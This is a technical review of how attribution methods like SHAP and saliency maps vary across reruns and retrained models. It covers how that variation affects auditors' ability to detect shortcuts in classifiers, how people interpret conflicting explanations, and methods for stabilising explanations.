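Cleaning up noisy attributions can also remove real differences between models. Bansal and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with the version trained to resist adversarial changes. The plain gradient maps of the two networks had an average SSIM of 0.239. Replacing only the ordinary network's maps with Guided Backprop maps raised the similarity to 0.377. SmoothGrad raised it by a factor of up to about 1.4 as the number of noisy copies grew. With SmoothGrad, the similarity also rose on two other measures, including rank correlation, so a loss of contrast in the smoothed maps cannot fully explain the increase.

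An auditor who compared these maps might think the two networks worked more alike than they did. However, neither network had a known fault, and both may have relied on largely the same parts of each photograph. In that case, the smoother maps would have revealed a similarity that noise had hidden. The results for SHAP with cluster centres are clearer evidence that making explanations more stable can make them less accurate.

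Some explainers also have biases that averaging over seeds does not remove. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas. The labels were also random, so neither the tokens nor their positions carried any information about them. For each of six explainers, they recorded which position scored highest in each test sequence and pooled the results from ten seeds. An explainer with no position bias would score each position highest 5% of the time.

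They measured the departure from this even spread with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For sequences of full stops and commas, the distance for plain gradients was 0.53 with BERT and 0.66 with ModernBERT, where the first token ranked highest far too often. For Integrated Gradients, it was only 0.11 and 0.16. The preferences differed between seeds by more than chance would explain, but they remained after pooling.

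If the same preferences appeared in a real audit, a cue in an unfavoured position could rank low no matter how many seeds the auditor averaged over. Kamp and colleagues did not plant a cue to test this. Part of the preference may also be faithful, because a model trained on random labels can still respond more strongly to some positions than to others. When the models learned the real task of recognizing texts about causes and effects, the preferences were mostly slight. BERT's explanations leaned towards the last of three sentences.

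### Reliance that changes with the seed

So far, the low scores in the detection example have counted as errors. But retraining can also change how much a model relies on a shortcut, and a change in the attribution to that shortcut would then be a correct warning.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models were between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate, and pairs of models gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

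A common shortcut in this task is to answer yes whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The shortcut fails if the first sentence is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the second is "The doctor paid the actor". On examples with this overlap where the correct answer is no, the models' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, so none of them seems to have avoided the shortcut entirely, but some relied on it much more than others.

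The models also seem to differ in kind. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that the models that did relatively well on these sentences and the models that failed lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. A basin is a region of weights with low training error, surrounded by weights with higher error. This fits the idea that retraining can lead to one of two strategies.

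*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports similar variation in gender stereotypes. The researchers fine-tuned five separately pretrained copies of a larger BERT with 20 seeds each, giving 100 models per task. In one task, the model scores how similar two sentences are. The researchers tested whether it rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to a sentence about a woman or one about a man, and did the same for many other occupations. They correlated the results with the real share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, although their similarity scores all matched human ratings about equally well (0.87 to 0.90).

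In the other task, the model works out which noun a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with the employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Accuracy was only weakly correlated with how strongly a model relied on gender, with rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08 in the two tasks.

Recent speech models also show large hidden differences between seeds. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), word error rates across six seeds differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from a familiar source, but by up to 8.57 points on another collection. The seed with the lowest error rate on the familiar recordings had the highest on the other collection. The study concerns differences in error rates between groups of speakers, so it does not show that a shortcut was responsible.

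These studies measured differences in the models' behavior but did not test whether attributions would reveal them. Word overlap would be hard to see in an attribution, because it is a relation between two sentences and no single word represents it. A gendered pronoun would make a better test because it has its own score. Researchers could rank the 100 pronoun models by how strongly their answers follow gender stereotypes, and then by the pronoun's average score. If the two rankings agreed, much of the variation in the attributions would reflect real differences in how much the models rely on the pronoun, and averaging the attributions over seeds would hide which models were worst.

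### From inconsistent explanations to spurious correlations

Watson and colleagues suggest that explanations of their chest X-ray networks may change after retraining because the networks rely on spurious correlations. To rule out poor explanations as the cause, they computed two measures of explanation quality and found that these were only weakly correlated with consistency (0.4 and −0.3). But the correlations could also be weak if the explanations were poor for every model. They themselves make their conclusion conditional on the explanations being faithful.

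The auditor still has to test how the networks behave, for example by replacing the background of an X-ray and comparing how much each network's output changes. Without such a test, the auditor can't rule out that the maps differ because of noise or because the networks use different but medically relevant parts of the lungs. Even if both networks use the background, the auditor would also need evidence that its link with the diagnosis is spurious.

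Inconsistency is also too common to identify faulty models. In the same study, individual networks trained on handwritten digits were 95 to 99% accurate but had consistencies close to 0. A model with consistent explanations can still be faulty. If a shortcut predicts the label very well, every retrained network may learn it, so the same irrelevant cue could appear each time. Even the highly consistent support vector machines could have relied on the same shortcut after every retraining.

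### A shortcut measure that stays stable

Achara and colleagues found that a measure of a strong shortcut can stay steady when the seed changes. Their method, OSCAR, compares how the audited model, a balanced model and a sex predictor rank the regions of an image. In the celebrity photographs, the audited model classified hair as blond or not, and only 50 of its 10,000 training images broke the link between blond hair and women. After accounting for the balanced model, the correlation between the rankings of the audited model and the sex predictor was 0.96 for one type of network and 0.85 for another.

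When Achara and colleagues added more images that broke the link, the correlation fell and eventually became negative. On chest X-rays, it moved towards zero. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose at the same time, which suggests that the measure tracks how much the model relies on the spurious signal. They then retrained all three models with several seeds, and the correlation hardly changed, although they report this test only for the celebrity photographs.

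Combining the maps of the whole test set removes much of the noise in individual maps. The near-perfect link between gender and hair colour probably also made the measure more stable, because it pushed every retrained network strongly towards using gender. With a weaker link, networks might rely on gender to different degrees, and the measure could vary more.

Achara and colleagues also checked whether the regions they had found affected the predictions. They weakened the regions linked to gender inside the network and strengthened those linked to hair colour. For a ResNet50 on the celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-classified group rose from 21% to 75%. With randomly shuffled maps, it stayed at 21% on average. On chest X-rays, the same step had little effect. It raised accuracy for the worst-classified group from 26% to 30% in one network and lowered it from 35% to 33% in another.

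An auditor who already suspects a particular shortcut and can combine many images can therefore sometimes detect it despite the variation between retrained models. Weak or unexpected shortcuts are harder to detect, and the gap between clean and faulty models may then be small compared with that variation.

### An experiment to isolate the effect of instability

To test the causal claim, researchers would have to change how much the attributions vary and keep everything else the same. For rerun variation, the experiment could work as follows:

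1. Train some models with a planted cue and some without it. Add the cue to test inputs and remove it again to measure how much each model relies on it.
2. Explain each model in two ways, with a single run of SHAP that uses 100 random background rows and with the average of 100 such runs. The expected scores are the same in both versions, so only the variation differs. Cluster centres would not be suitable because they also change the expected scores.
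3. Randomly assign one version to each auditor, without mentioning the cue, and compare how often the two groups find it at the same false-alarm rate.

If the auditors found the cue more often with the averaged version, instability would have been hiding it. If they missed it equally often with both versions, the cause would lie in the explainer or in how people read the scores. The experiment would need about 150 audits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 26% to 41% at the usual 5% significance level.

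The effect of variation from retraining is harder to isolate, because an attribution averaged over several models no longer describes any one of them. Researchers could instead select retrained models whose behaviour shows that they rely on the cue equally, and check whether auditors miss the cue mainly in the models where its attribution score is low.

Adebayo et al., Zhou et al., and Cardozo et al. all planted cues, but they did not compare how well auditors find a cue when using noisy and steady versions of the same attribution. Hwang et al. compared more and less stable versions of SHAP, but did not plant a cue. None of the four studies tests whether instability causes auditors to miss the fault.

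## What people conclude from explanations that vary

A user who sees only one attribution cannot tell that another run might have given a different one. If the user sees several that conflict, they know something is wrong but have to decide which to believe, if any.

### Readers who see one explanation

People often see only one run partly because computing explanations can take a long time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a graphics processor to explain the 9,000 test cases in Give Me Some Credit once, so five runs would take about five days. One run takes roughly ten seconds per person, which is short for a single case but adds up for a lender that explains every decision.

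Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists from American technology and finance companies about how they read attributions. Twenty-one said the set of top features was the most critical information, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. Nineteen also relied on whether a feature pushed the output up or down, and 18 looked closely at the order. Reruns can change both the set and the order, so they can alter the information these data scientists use most.

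One data scientist described two explanations of the same loan refusal. In one, a bankruptcy pushed the model towards refusing, and in the other it pushed the model away. The data scientist would trust the prediction with the first explanation but not the second. If two runs differed in this way, whether a reader who saw only one trusted the prediction would depend on chance.

It is less clear how much attributions influence a person's overall verdict on a model. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal-recognition software. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and attribution maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. One model was sound. The others had learned from images with a spurious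 background or from wrong labels, had random weights in the top layer, or had to classify breeds they had not been trained on. The table shows the paper's median ratings.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the models with wrong labels, random weights or unfamiliar breeds mainly because the predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rely primarily on predictions, even when they have attributions.

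The model with the spurious background is a partial exception. For each explainer, most participants said the map did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. With two of the three explainers, participants also rated this model lower than the sound model, although some still recommended it. All the participants who gave these ratings saw maps, so the ratings do not show what they would have concluded from the predictions alone.

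The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues included that comparison. About half of its 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly chose which participants to tell about possible spurious signals. They tested SmoothGrad, TCAV (which measures how strongly a model responds to a user-defined concept), and a method that ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. In a control condition, participants saw only the predictions. The table gives the median recommendations on the same five-point scale.

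| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who used TCAV and knew about the possible signals rejected the spurious model. SmoothGrad may still have had some effect, since the spurious model's median score was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with predictions alone. The sound model still received a 4 with SmoothGrad, so the maps did not just make people more cautious about every model. The difference from the control condition was statistically significant only for participants who had not been told about the signals. The maps seem to have raised doubts about the spurious model without persuading people to reject it.

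Neither study varied how stable the attributions were. If people judge a model mainly by its predictions, an unstable attribution map will rarely change their judgment. Instability matters more when the predictions look right and only the map gives any sign of a fault, as often happens when a model relies on a shortcut that works on ordinary test data.

People may also depend more on explanations when they cannot check the answer themselves. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that their 2020 participants may have relied on the predictions because they could recognize the dogs. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) supports this idea with an experiment that grouped participants by whether they knew how to solve a problem. Those who did were most accurate when they saw only the model's answer. For those who were unsure, a short summary of the model's reasoning was the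 most harmful type of explanation, making them especially likely to accept a wrong answer. A loan officer is similarly unsure, because nobody knows at the time of the decision whether the applicant would repay.

### Readers who see conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study of how people choose between conflicting explanations. Of the 25 participants, 13 worked or studied at universities and 12 worked in industry. Participants compared pairs of explanations for a neural network that predicts a defendant's risk of reoffending from seven features. In 68% of the answers, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

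The participants then said which explanation they would rely on. When explanations disagreed, they chose SHAP 66.7% of the time. They chose Gradient × Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, only 7.0% of the time. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- One method seemed better in general, for example because of its theory or because it was newer (33%).
- One explanation fitted their intuition better (32%).
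- LIME and SHAP seemed more suitable for tabular data (23%).

When asked about their own work, 14 of 19 practitioners said they had come across such conflicts. Seven of the 14 resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested using a measure such as faithfulness. According to the paper's summary, 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule or no solution, but that is only 12 people.

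These conflicts were between different explainers, and random sampling probably contributed little to them. The data had only seven features, so Krishna and colleagues could evaluate every coalition for SHAP. They also gave LIME enough altered copies that adding more hardly changed its explanations.

Most of the participants' reasons would not help someone choose between two runs of SHAP, because both runs use the same theory and are equally suited to tabular data. With little to go on except intuition, an auditor could dismiss the run that reveals a shortcut as implausible. A more suspicious auditor might instead take that run seriously. One participant saw an explanation that gave weight only to age and race as a possible sign of biased data.

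Other studies suggest that experts tend to trust explanations that match what they already believe. In *Trusting the Explainers* (2022), educators compared three methods for explaining predictions of student success and disagreed about which to trust because they had different beliefs about what helps students succeed. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) found that domain experts based their trust on whether an explanation agreed with their knowledge. Laypeople tended to base theirs on how faithful it was, although not all of those results were statistically significant. An expert who expects a model to reason like a specialist may therefore be quick to choose whichever run supports that expectation.

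A reader might also reject all the explanations, or even the model. Bove and colleagues warn that people may take unstable explanations as proof that a model is unfair. This would be a mistake if, for example, two SHAP runs differed only in their background rows.

Researchers have also tested how people react to contradictions in text. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional language model. Some answers came with an explanation, and three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but it then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

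Participants agreed with the wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent. Noticing a contradiction may therefore make people more careful, but participants still accepted the wrong answer most of the time.

Kim and colleagues did not create the contradictions on purpose, so differences between the questions could explain part of the effect. In all three cases, the explanation also included information that pointed to the right answer. The population figures show that only about half of South Americans live in Brazil. Another explanation claimed that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. Participants may have used these facts to correct the answer, without treating the contradiction itself as a sign of unreliability. With two conflicting attributions,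 users usually can't tell from the attributions which one is right.

Attributions are also supposed to describe the model, whereas the explanations in this experiment gave reasons why an answer was true, and Kim and colleagues did not assume that these reasons described how the model had reached it. A reader can find a contradiction within a paragraph by reading carefully, but can discover variation between runs only by running the explainer again. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about readers who see a single attribution.

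Conflicting explanations might be useful if they led people to examine the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system less used the evidence more often. The correlation was weak (−0.29) and does not show which caused the other, but one participant said they had to check the system's claims because they distrusted it. An auditor who distrusts two conflicting attributions might likewise test the model directly.

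None of these experiments showed people several runs of the same explainer or attributions with error margins. Bove and colleagues note that some researchers want to measure instability and show it to users as a form of uncertainty. The display would need careful design, because few readers could tell from the error margins of two close scores how often their order would reverse. Hwang and colleagues also point out that readers can't judge from standard deviations alone whether the variation is substantial.

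### How choosing among runs can hide a fault

An analyst who can rerun an explainer also has to decide when to stop. Suppose a postcode's exact score places it among the top three features, but 30% of runs leave it out of the top three. If the analyst does three independent runs and examines all of them, the postcode is missing from every list only $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$ of the time.

Now suppose the analyst finds the postcode surprising and reruns SHAP to check whether it was a fluke. If the postcode is missing from the second list, the analyst stops. Otherwise, the analyst runs SHAP a third and final time. The final list omits the postcode unless it appears in all three runs, so this procedure gives false reassurance $1 - 0.7^3 = 66\%$ of the time.

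| Runs in which the feature reaches the top three | One run misses it | All three runs miss it | Stopping at the first reassuring run, up to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 70% | 30% | 2.7% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 88% |

The extra runs help an analyst who examines all of them, but they harm one who keeps only the last. In the 70% case, more than half of the reassuring results come after at least one run that showed the postcode. If the audit report includes only the final list, its readers cannot know about the earlier warning.

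The analyst need not intend to hide anything. Checking surprising results is good practice, but it causes a problem when reassuring results don't get the same scrutiny. The problem can also develop gradually, as an analyst corrects the code, adjusts a setting and reruns the explanation until it looks sensible. At the speed Hwang and colleagues report, a rerun for one applicant takes only about ten seconds, so the analyst has little reason not to try again.

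Selection can also create false alarms. If a harmless feature reaches the top three in 20% of runs, an auditor looking for a fault who tries up to three runs has a 49% chance of seeing it there. These calculations assume that each run uses a new seed.

Choosing among retrained models is harder to judge. If an analyst retrains a credit model until postcode drops out of the top three features, the new model may rely on postcode less, or the lower score may be due to chance.

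People can also deliberately choose an explanation because it serves their interests. Bove and colleagues raise this risk for several kinds of conflicting explanations.

### Reasons for a refused applicant

A person refused credit has to rely on whichever run of the explainer the lender chose, and usually has no access to the model or the explainer. Hwang and colleagues ask which explanation Alice should trust and which factors she should act on. One of her two lists suggests saving more, which could take months, and the other suggests borrowing less, which might mean giving up what she needed the loan for.

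The reasons the lender gives also affect whether Alice can find a mistake in her data. If the lender names her credit history, she has a reason to check her credit record. If it names the size of the loan, she may never check the record, even if an error in it contributed to the refusal.

Even a stable attribution can be poor advice. It shows how much each feature contributed compared with the background data, but not what change would lead to approval. The model gave Alice a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. Suppose her low savings contributed 10 percentage points and the model adds up the contributions. If she raised her savings to the background average, her probability would fall only to 84%, and a lender that refuses everyone above 50% would still turn her down.

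A counterfactual explanation addresses this problem more directly by describing a change that would lead to a different outcome. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactuals that give a single value for a feature and counterfactuals that give an interval. Only the intervals significantly increased people's reliance on the AI compared with no explanation, and this effect disappeared when key features were hidden. The result is about reliance, so it does not show that intervals would help applicants get a loan. Bove and colleagues also note that explainers that offer several counterfactuals may suggest contradictory actions.

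In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, also entitle refused applicants to a statement of the specific principal reasons. Under the rule's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender doesn't have to use a particular method of selecting them. A factor can meet this standard and still appear as a principal reason in only some runs. For example, every feature in Alice's lists was an input to the model, but the lists differ on which features mattered most.

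Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and are based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Neither the American rule nor Article 86 specifically requires a lender to rerun an explainer before giving its reasons. A lender could therefore accurately report the result of a single SHAP run, and Alice would not know that another run might have given her different reasons.

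## Ways to audit a model when its explanations vary

An auditor first has to decide whether to audit the current model or the procedure that trains it. An applicant refused by a bank wants to know what the current model did, and rerunning the explainer on that model helps answer this. A regulator who expects the bank to retrain the model every month may care more about what the training procedure tends to produce, which the auditor can study by retraining the model. An average over retrained models can give the wrong answer about the current one.

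### Repeated runs on one model

A larger background makes SHAP more stable, as Yuan and colleagues found when they increased it from 100 rows to 1,000. An auditor can get the same benefit by running SHAP 20 times, with 100 new background rows each time, and averaging the scores. If every run evaluates all the coalitions, this average equals the result of one run on the combined 2,000 rows. Both methods take about the same amount of computation, but with separate runs the auditor can also see how much a single run can vary. At the speed Hwang and colleagues report, 20 runs for one applicant take just over three minutes.

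The auditor should fix the seeds and the number of runs before looking at any result, and then report every run, so that no one can stop at the first reassuring list. The report can give each feature's average score and how often it ranked in the top three. The average score gets closer to the exact Shapley value as the number of runs grows, but the frequency only estimates how likely another single run is to rank the feature in the top three. If two features tie for third place, each will appear there in about half of the runs, however many there are.

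The frequency with which a feature appears across runs is also an estimate. If a postcode reaches the top three in 14 of 20 runs, the standard error of that 70% is about 10 percentage points. If it reaches the top three in none of them, its true frequency could still be as high as 14%, because a feature with that frequency has about a 5% chance of being absent from all 20 lists. Repeated runs also don't help if the explainer gives a cue a low score every time.

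### RoSHAP

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, look at how the scores vary when the training data change. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample, which picks rows from the dataset at random with replacement. It contains about 63% of the original rows, some of them more than once.
2. Train a new model on the sample.
3. Compute SHAP scores for the rows left out of the sample, and add up the absolute scores of each feature.
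4. Repeat many times and summarize each feature's totals.

The summary is a single number,

$$\text{RoSHAP} = (1 - P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}$$

where $P_0$ is the share of runs in which the feature's total is zero, $m$ is the median of the totals that are not zero, and $s$ is the standard deviation of all the totals. A feature ranks high if the models use it often, give it large scores and do so consistently.

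Xiang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 600 rows and 1,000 features, only ten of which carried information about the label. With 1,000 bootstrap runs, eight of the ten ranked in the top 12, and the lowest-ranked of the ten came 85th. With ten runs, eight still ranked in the top 12, but the lowest fell to 317th. An ordinary SHAP analysis of one model put five of the ten in the top 12 and ranked the most informative feature 669th, with a score of 0.00.

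That low rank may have been correct for this model. Features that a tree model does not use get a score of exactly zero, and this model may not have used the most informative feature. RoSHAP ranked the feature first because most of the retrained models used it. That ranking is an improvement for a scientist looking for informative genes, but an auditor of the single model could wrongly conclude from it that the model relies on the feature.

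The formula can also understate the importance of a shortcut that only some of the models learn. Suppose half of the retrained models ignore a hospital tag and the other half give it a total score of 10. Then $P_0$ is 0.5, $m$ is 10 and $s$ is 5, so the tag's RoSHAP score is 10. A harmless feature with a median of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 has about the same average total, but its RoSHAP score is 25. A cue that half of the models rely on heavily is a serious finding, so an auditor should look at $P_0$ and $m$ separately.

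Xiang and colleagues retrained an image classifier 50 times. For a photo of a car that the classifier misclassified as a bird, the combined map attributed most of the prediction to the sky. This suggests that the classifier uses sky as a shortcut for predicting birds, but they did not replace the sky to check. The method varies only the training data. Xiang and colleagues leave variation from the model's own randomness, such as its starting weights, to future work.

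### Averaging over independently trained models

*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) presents DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which averages SHAP scores over independently trained models. The method is designed for gradient boosting, which builds a model from a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. If two features carry nearly the same information, the first tree splits on one of them almost arbitrarily. This choice shapes the errors that later trees correct, and those trees tend to use the same feature. Over thousands of trees, that feature can receive most of the credit.

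DASH trains 200 models with randomly chosen settings. Each tree can use only 10 to 50% of the features, so different models have to use different features from a correlated group. DASH discards the models that predict clearly worse than the best one, selects up to 30 that differ most in the features they use, and averages their SHAP scores. It also reports how much each feature's score varies across the models.

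On a breast cancer dataset, the ranking's stability was 0.376 for the best single model and 0.925 with DASH, where 1 means repeats give identical rankings. Retraining with different seeds and averaging gave 0.862. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9 between features, seed averaging did as well as DASH (both about 0.98). One very large model with the same total number of trees did worse than an ordinary single model. So most of the benefit seems to come from training the models independently. Seed averaging may also suit an audit better, because DASH deliberately varies settings that the bank keeps fixed.

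In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads give a formula for the number of models needed to put two features in the right order:

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the mean difference between the two features' scores, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. Averaging over $M$ models reduces the standard deviation to $s/\sqrt{M}$. If the average difference is normally distributed, it has the wrong sign 5% of the time when $d$ is 1.645 times $s/\sqrt{M}$. Solving for $M$ gives the formula, since 1.645 squared is about 2.71.

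With a gap of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the formula gives 2.71 × 0.0025/0.0004 = 16.9, so the auditor needs 17 models.

| Models averaged | Chance that the order is reversed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 17 | 5% |
| 25 | 2.3% |
| 34 | 1% |

Caraker and colleagues recommend at least 25 models to bring the rate of reversals below 1%. In this example, 25 are too few because the gap is small compared with the variation. Halving the gap would quadruple the number needed. If two correlated features are interchangeable, the gap is zero and no number of models is enough to rank them, so DASH reports a tie.

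The auditor does not know $d$ and $s$ in advance and has to estimate them from a first batch of models. Caraker and colleagues suggest training at least five and computing

$$Z = \frac{|\bar{d}|}{\hat{s}/\sqrt{M}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ and $\hat{s}$ are the estimates from the batch. They call the order of a pair unstable if $Z$ is below 1.96. With only five models, this cutoff is too lenient, because $\hat{s}$ is itself uncertain. Two features with equal true scores would pass as stable about 12% of the time instead of 5%. A cutoff of 2.78 would correct this.

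### Ensembles that can abstain

A bank could also deploy several models together. In the selective ensembles of Black and colleagues, networks trained with different seeds vote on each case, and the ensemble abstains if the winning margin is not statistically significant. With two labels and a 5% significance level, at least nine of ten networks must agree, or at least 15 of 20. An ensemble of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a probability of 2 × ½⁵ = 6.25% if both labels are equally likely.

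Ensembles of ten or more networks never gave the same test case different labels, but they sometimes abstained, and someone has to decide those cases another way. On the Adult income data, ensembles of ten abstained in 4.3% of cases and ensembles of 20 in 2.4%. On German Credit, the figures were 29.1% and 16.5%.

Averaging the networks' gradient maps roughly doubled their agreement on the main measures. If the bank deploys the average output of several models, averaging their SHAP attributions also gives the correct attribution for the deployed system, provided all use the same background data and coalitions. If the models vote instead, the averaged attribution is only approximately correct, because a vote ignores how confident each model is.

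Watson and colleagues found much smaller gains. An ensemble of three chest X-ray networks had a consistency of 0.337, compared with 0.333 for single networks. An ensemble of ten networks on handwritten digits reached 0.219, compared with 0 for a single ResNet18.

Their measure may explain part of the difference, because it depends on how well a classifier can tell two models' attributions apart. In the earlier example with 784 independent pixels, retraining shifted each pixel's score by a fifth of its standard deviation. Averaging over several networks reduces this shift but not how much the scores vary from image to image.

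| Networks in each ensemble | Shift, in standard deviations | Classifier accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 99.7% | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 94.7% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 81.2% | 0.38 |

Three networks cut the shift by more than 40%, but the consistency stays close to zero. The training methods may also have affected the results. Watson and colleagues trained the three X-ray networks on subsets of the data, which adds variation, and the ensemble of ten used a method that encourages its members to differ. The results therefore do not show that averaging leaves the top features as unstable as before.

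### Sentences and groups of features

Attributions also become more stable if SHAP scores fewer, larger units. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared scores for sentences with scores for words and word fragments, testing four types of language model on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. Over ten reruns of SHAP, the median overlap between the top quarters of the rankings was 12 to 67 percentage points higher for sentences.

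SHAP's explanations vary less when it scores whole sentences instead of words, largely because there are fewer coalitions, or combinations of kept and removed features, to evaluate. Zafar and colleagues let SHAP evaluate slightly more than 2,048 coalitions per text. A review with ten sentences has only 1,024, so SHAP can evaluate them all, whereas one with 200 words has about $10^{60}$. They also replaced missing words with a fixed placeholder instead of random background data, so the choice of coalitions was the only random step. Adding up word scores afterwards does not reduce the variation in the same way, because the errors in those scores remain. The resulting sentence scores often varied more than the word scores.

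Larger units helped less after retraining. The overlap rose by 5 to 22 points on film reviews and 9 to 17 points on medical abstracts, but fell by 4 to 25 points on Wikipedia articles. Retrained models can still rely on different sentences, and evaluating every coalition does not change that.

A bank could similarly group income with debt-to-income ratio. If they score 0.30 and 0.02 in one model, and 0.02 and 0.30 in a retrained model, the group's score could be about 0.32 both times. But grouping hides detail that an audit may need. A postcode grouped with length of residence and home ownership no longer has its own score, and two large effects in opposite directions can cancel out. In the beer reviews where the planted cue was the choice between "a" and "the", an auditor could not tell from a high score for a whole sentence that the article mattered.

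### Changing the cue and measuring the output

Auditors can avoid unstable attributions by testing the model's behaviour directly. They add, remove or replace the suspected cue and record how the output changes. The spurious score for planted hospital tags comes from one such test. If the model is deterministic, repeating the test on the same inputs gives the same result.

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) is an example for images. The suspected cue is texture, and the paper uses four kinds of test image.

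| Test images | What they measure |
|---|---|
| Object and texture match as in training | Ordinary performance |
| Object and texture point to different classes | Which of the two the model follows |
| Texture reduced or removed | Whether the object is enough |
| Object strongly reduced | Whether the texture is enough |

When an image's object and texture conflict, accuracy alone is not enough to identify a shortcut. Suppose two networks that choose among ten classes both pick the object's class for 40% of such images. The first picks the texture's class for 55%, so it clearly follows the texture. The second picks it for 7%, about what we would expect if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, so the conflicting images may simply confuse it.

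A test that edits a suspected cue out of the input depends on the quality of the edit. Removing a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence, and covering a hospital tag with a blank patch adds a new cue. The model may react to either. A person or program also has to propose the cue before it can be tested.

### Automatic proposals

*UNMASK* uses large language models to propose cues and then tests whether a text classifier relies on them. The main experiment concerns classifiers that judge whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The system works in five steps:

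1. A language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a rule that a computer can check, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". This produced 625 rules.
2. The system removes duplicates and repairs or discards rules that do not match their descriptions, which left 172.
3. It tests whether each rule predicts a label in one part of the data and repeats the test on the rest. It then keeps the ten best rules that do not largely duplicate each other.
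4. It applies the screening test described earlier, which uses texts where the cue suggests the wrong label. All ten rules passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, a related language model.
5. A language model rewrites texts so that the rule no longer matches but the correct label stays the same. A second language model checks the meaning. The cue counts as a verified shortcut if the classifier's probability for the suggested label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

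Nine of the ten cues passed the last step for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of them. The odds ratio compares the odds of the suggested label with and without the cue.

| Cue | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Change when removed (points) | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
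| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The cue with the highest odds ratio failed for both models, which the paper cites as evidence that a strong correlation in the data does not always become a shortcut in the model. But removing this cue changed the probability almost as much as removing negation did. The cue occurs in only 1% of the contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to establish the effect.

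The verdicts were the same for all three seeds used to train each classifier. However, these repeats all used the same ten rules, so they do not show whether the language model would propose the same cues again. Retraining BERT in a way that discounts the verified cues raised its accuracy from 52% to 65% on sentence pairs designed to expose the word-overlap shortcut. This supports the finding that BERT had relied on word overlap.

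On film reviews, the system tested 13 lists of words such as "awesome" or "stupid" and verified none. The classifier may still rely on such words, because an edit that preserves a negative review's meaning has to replace "stupid" with another negative expression, which the classifier can use instead.

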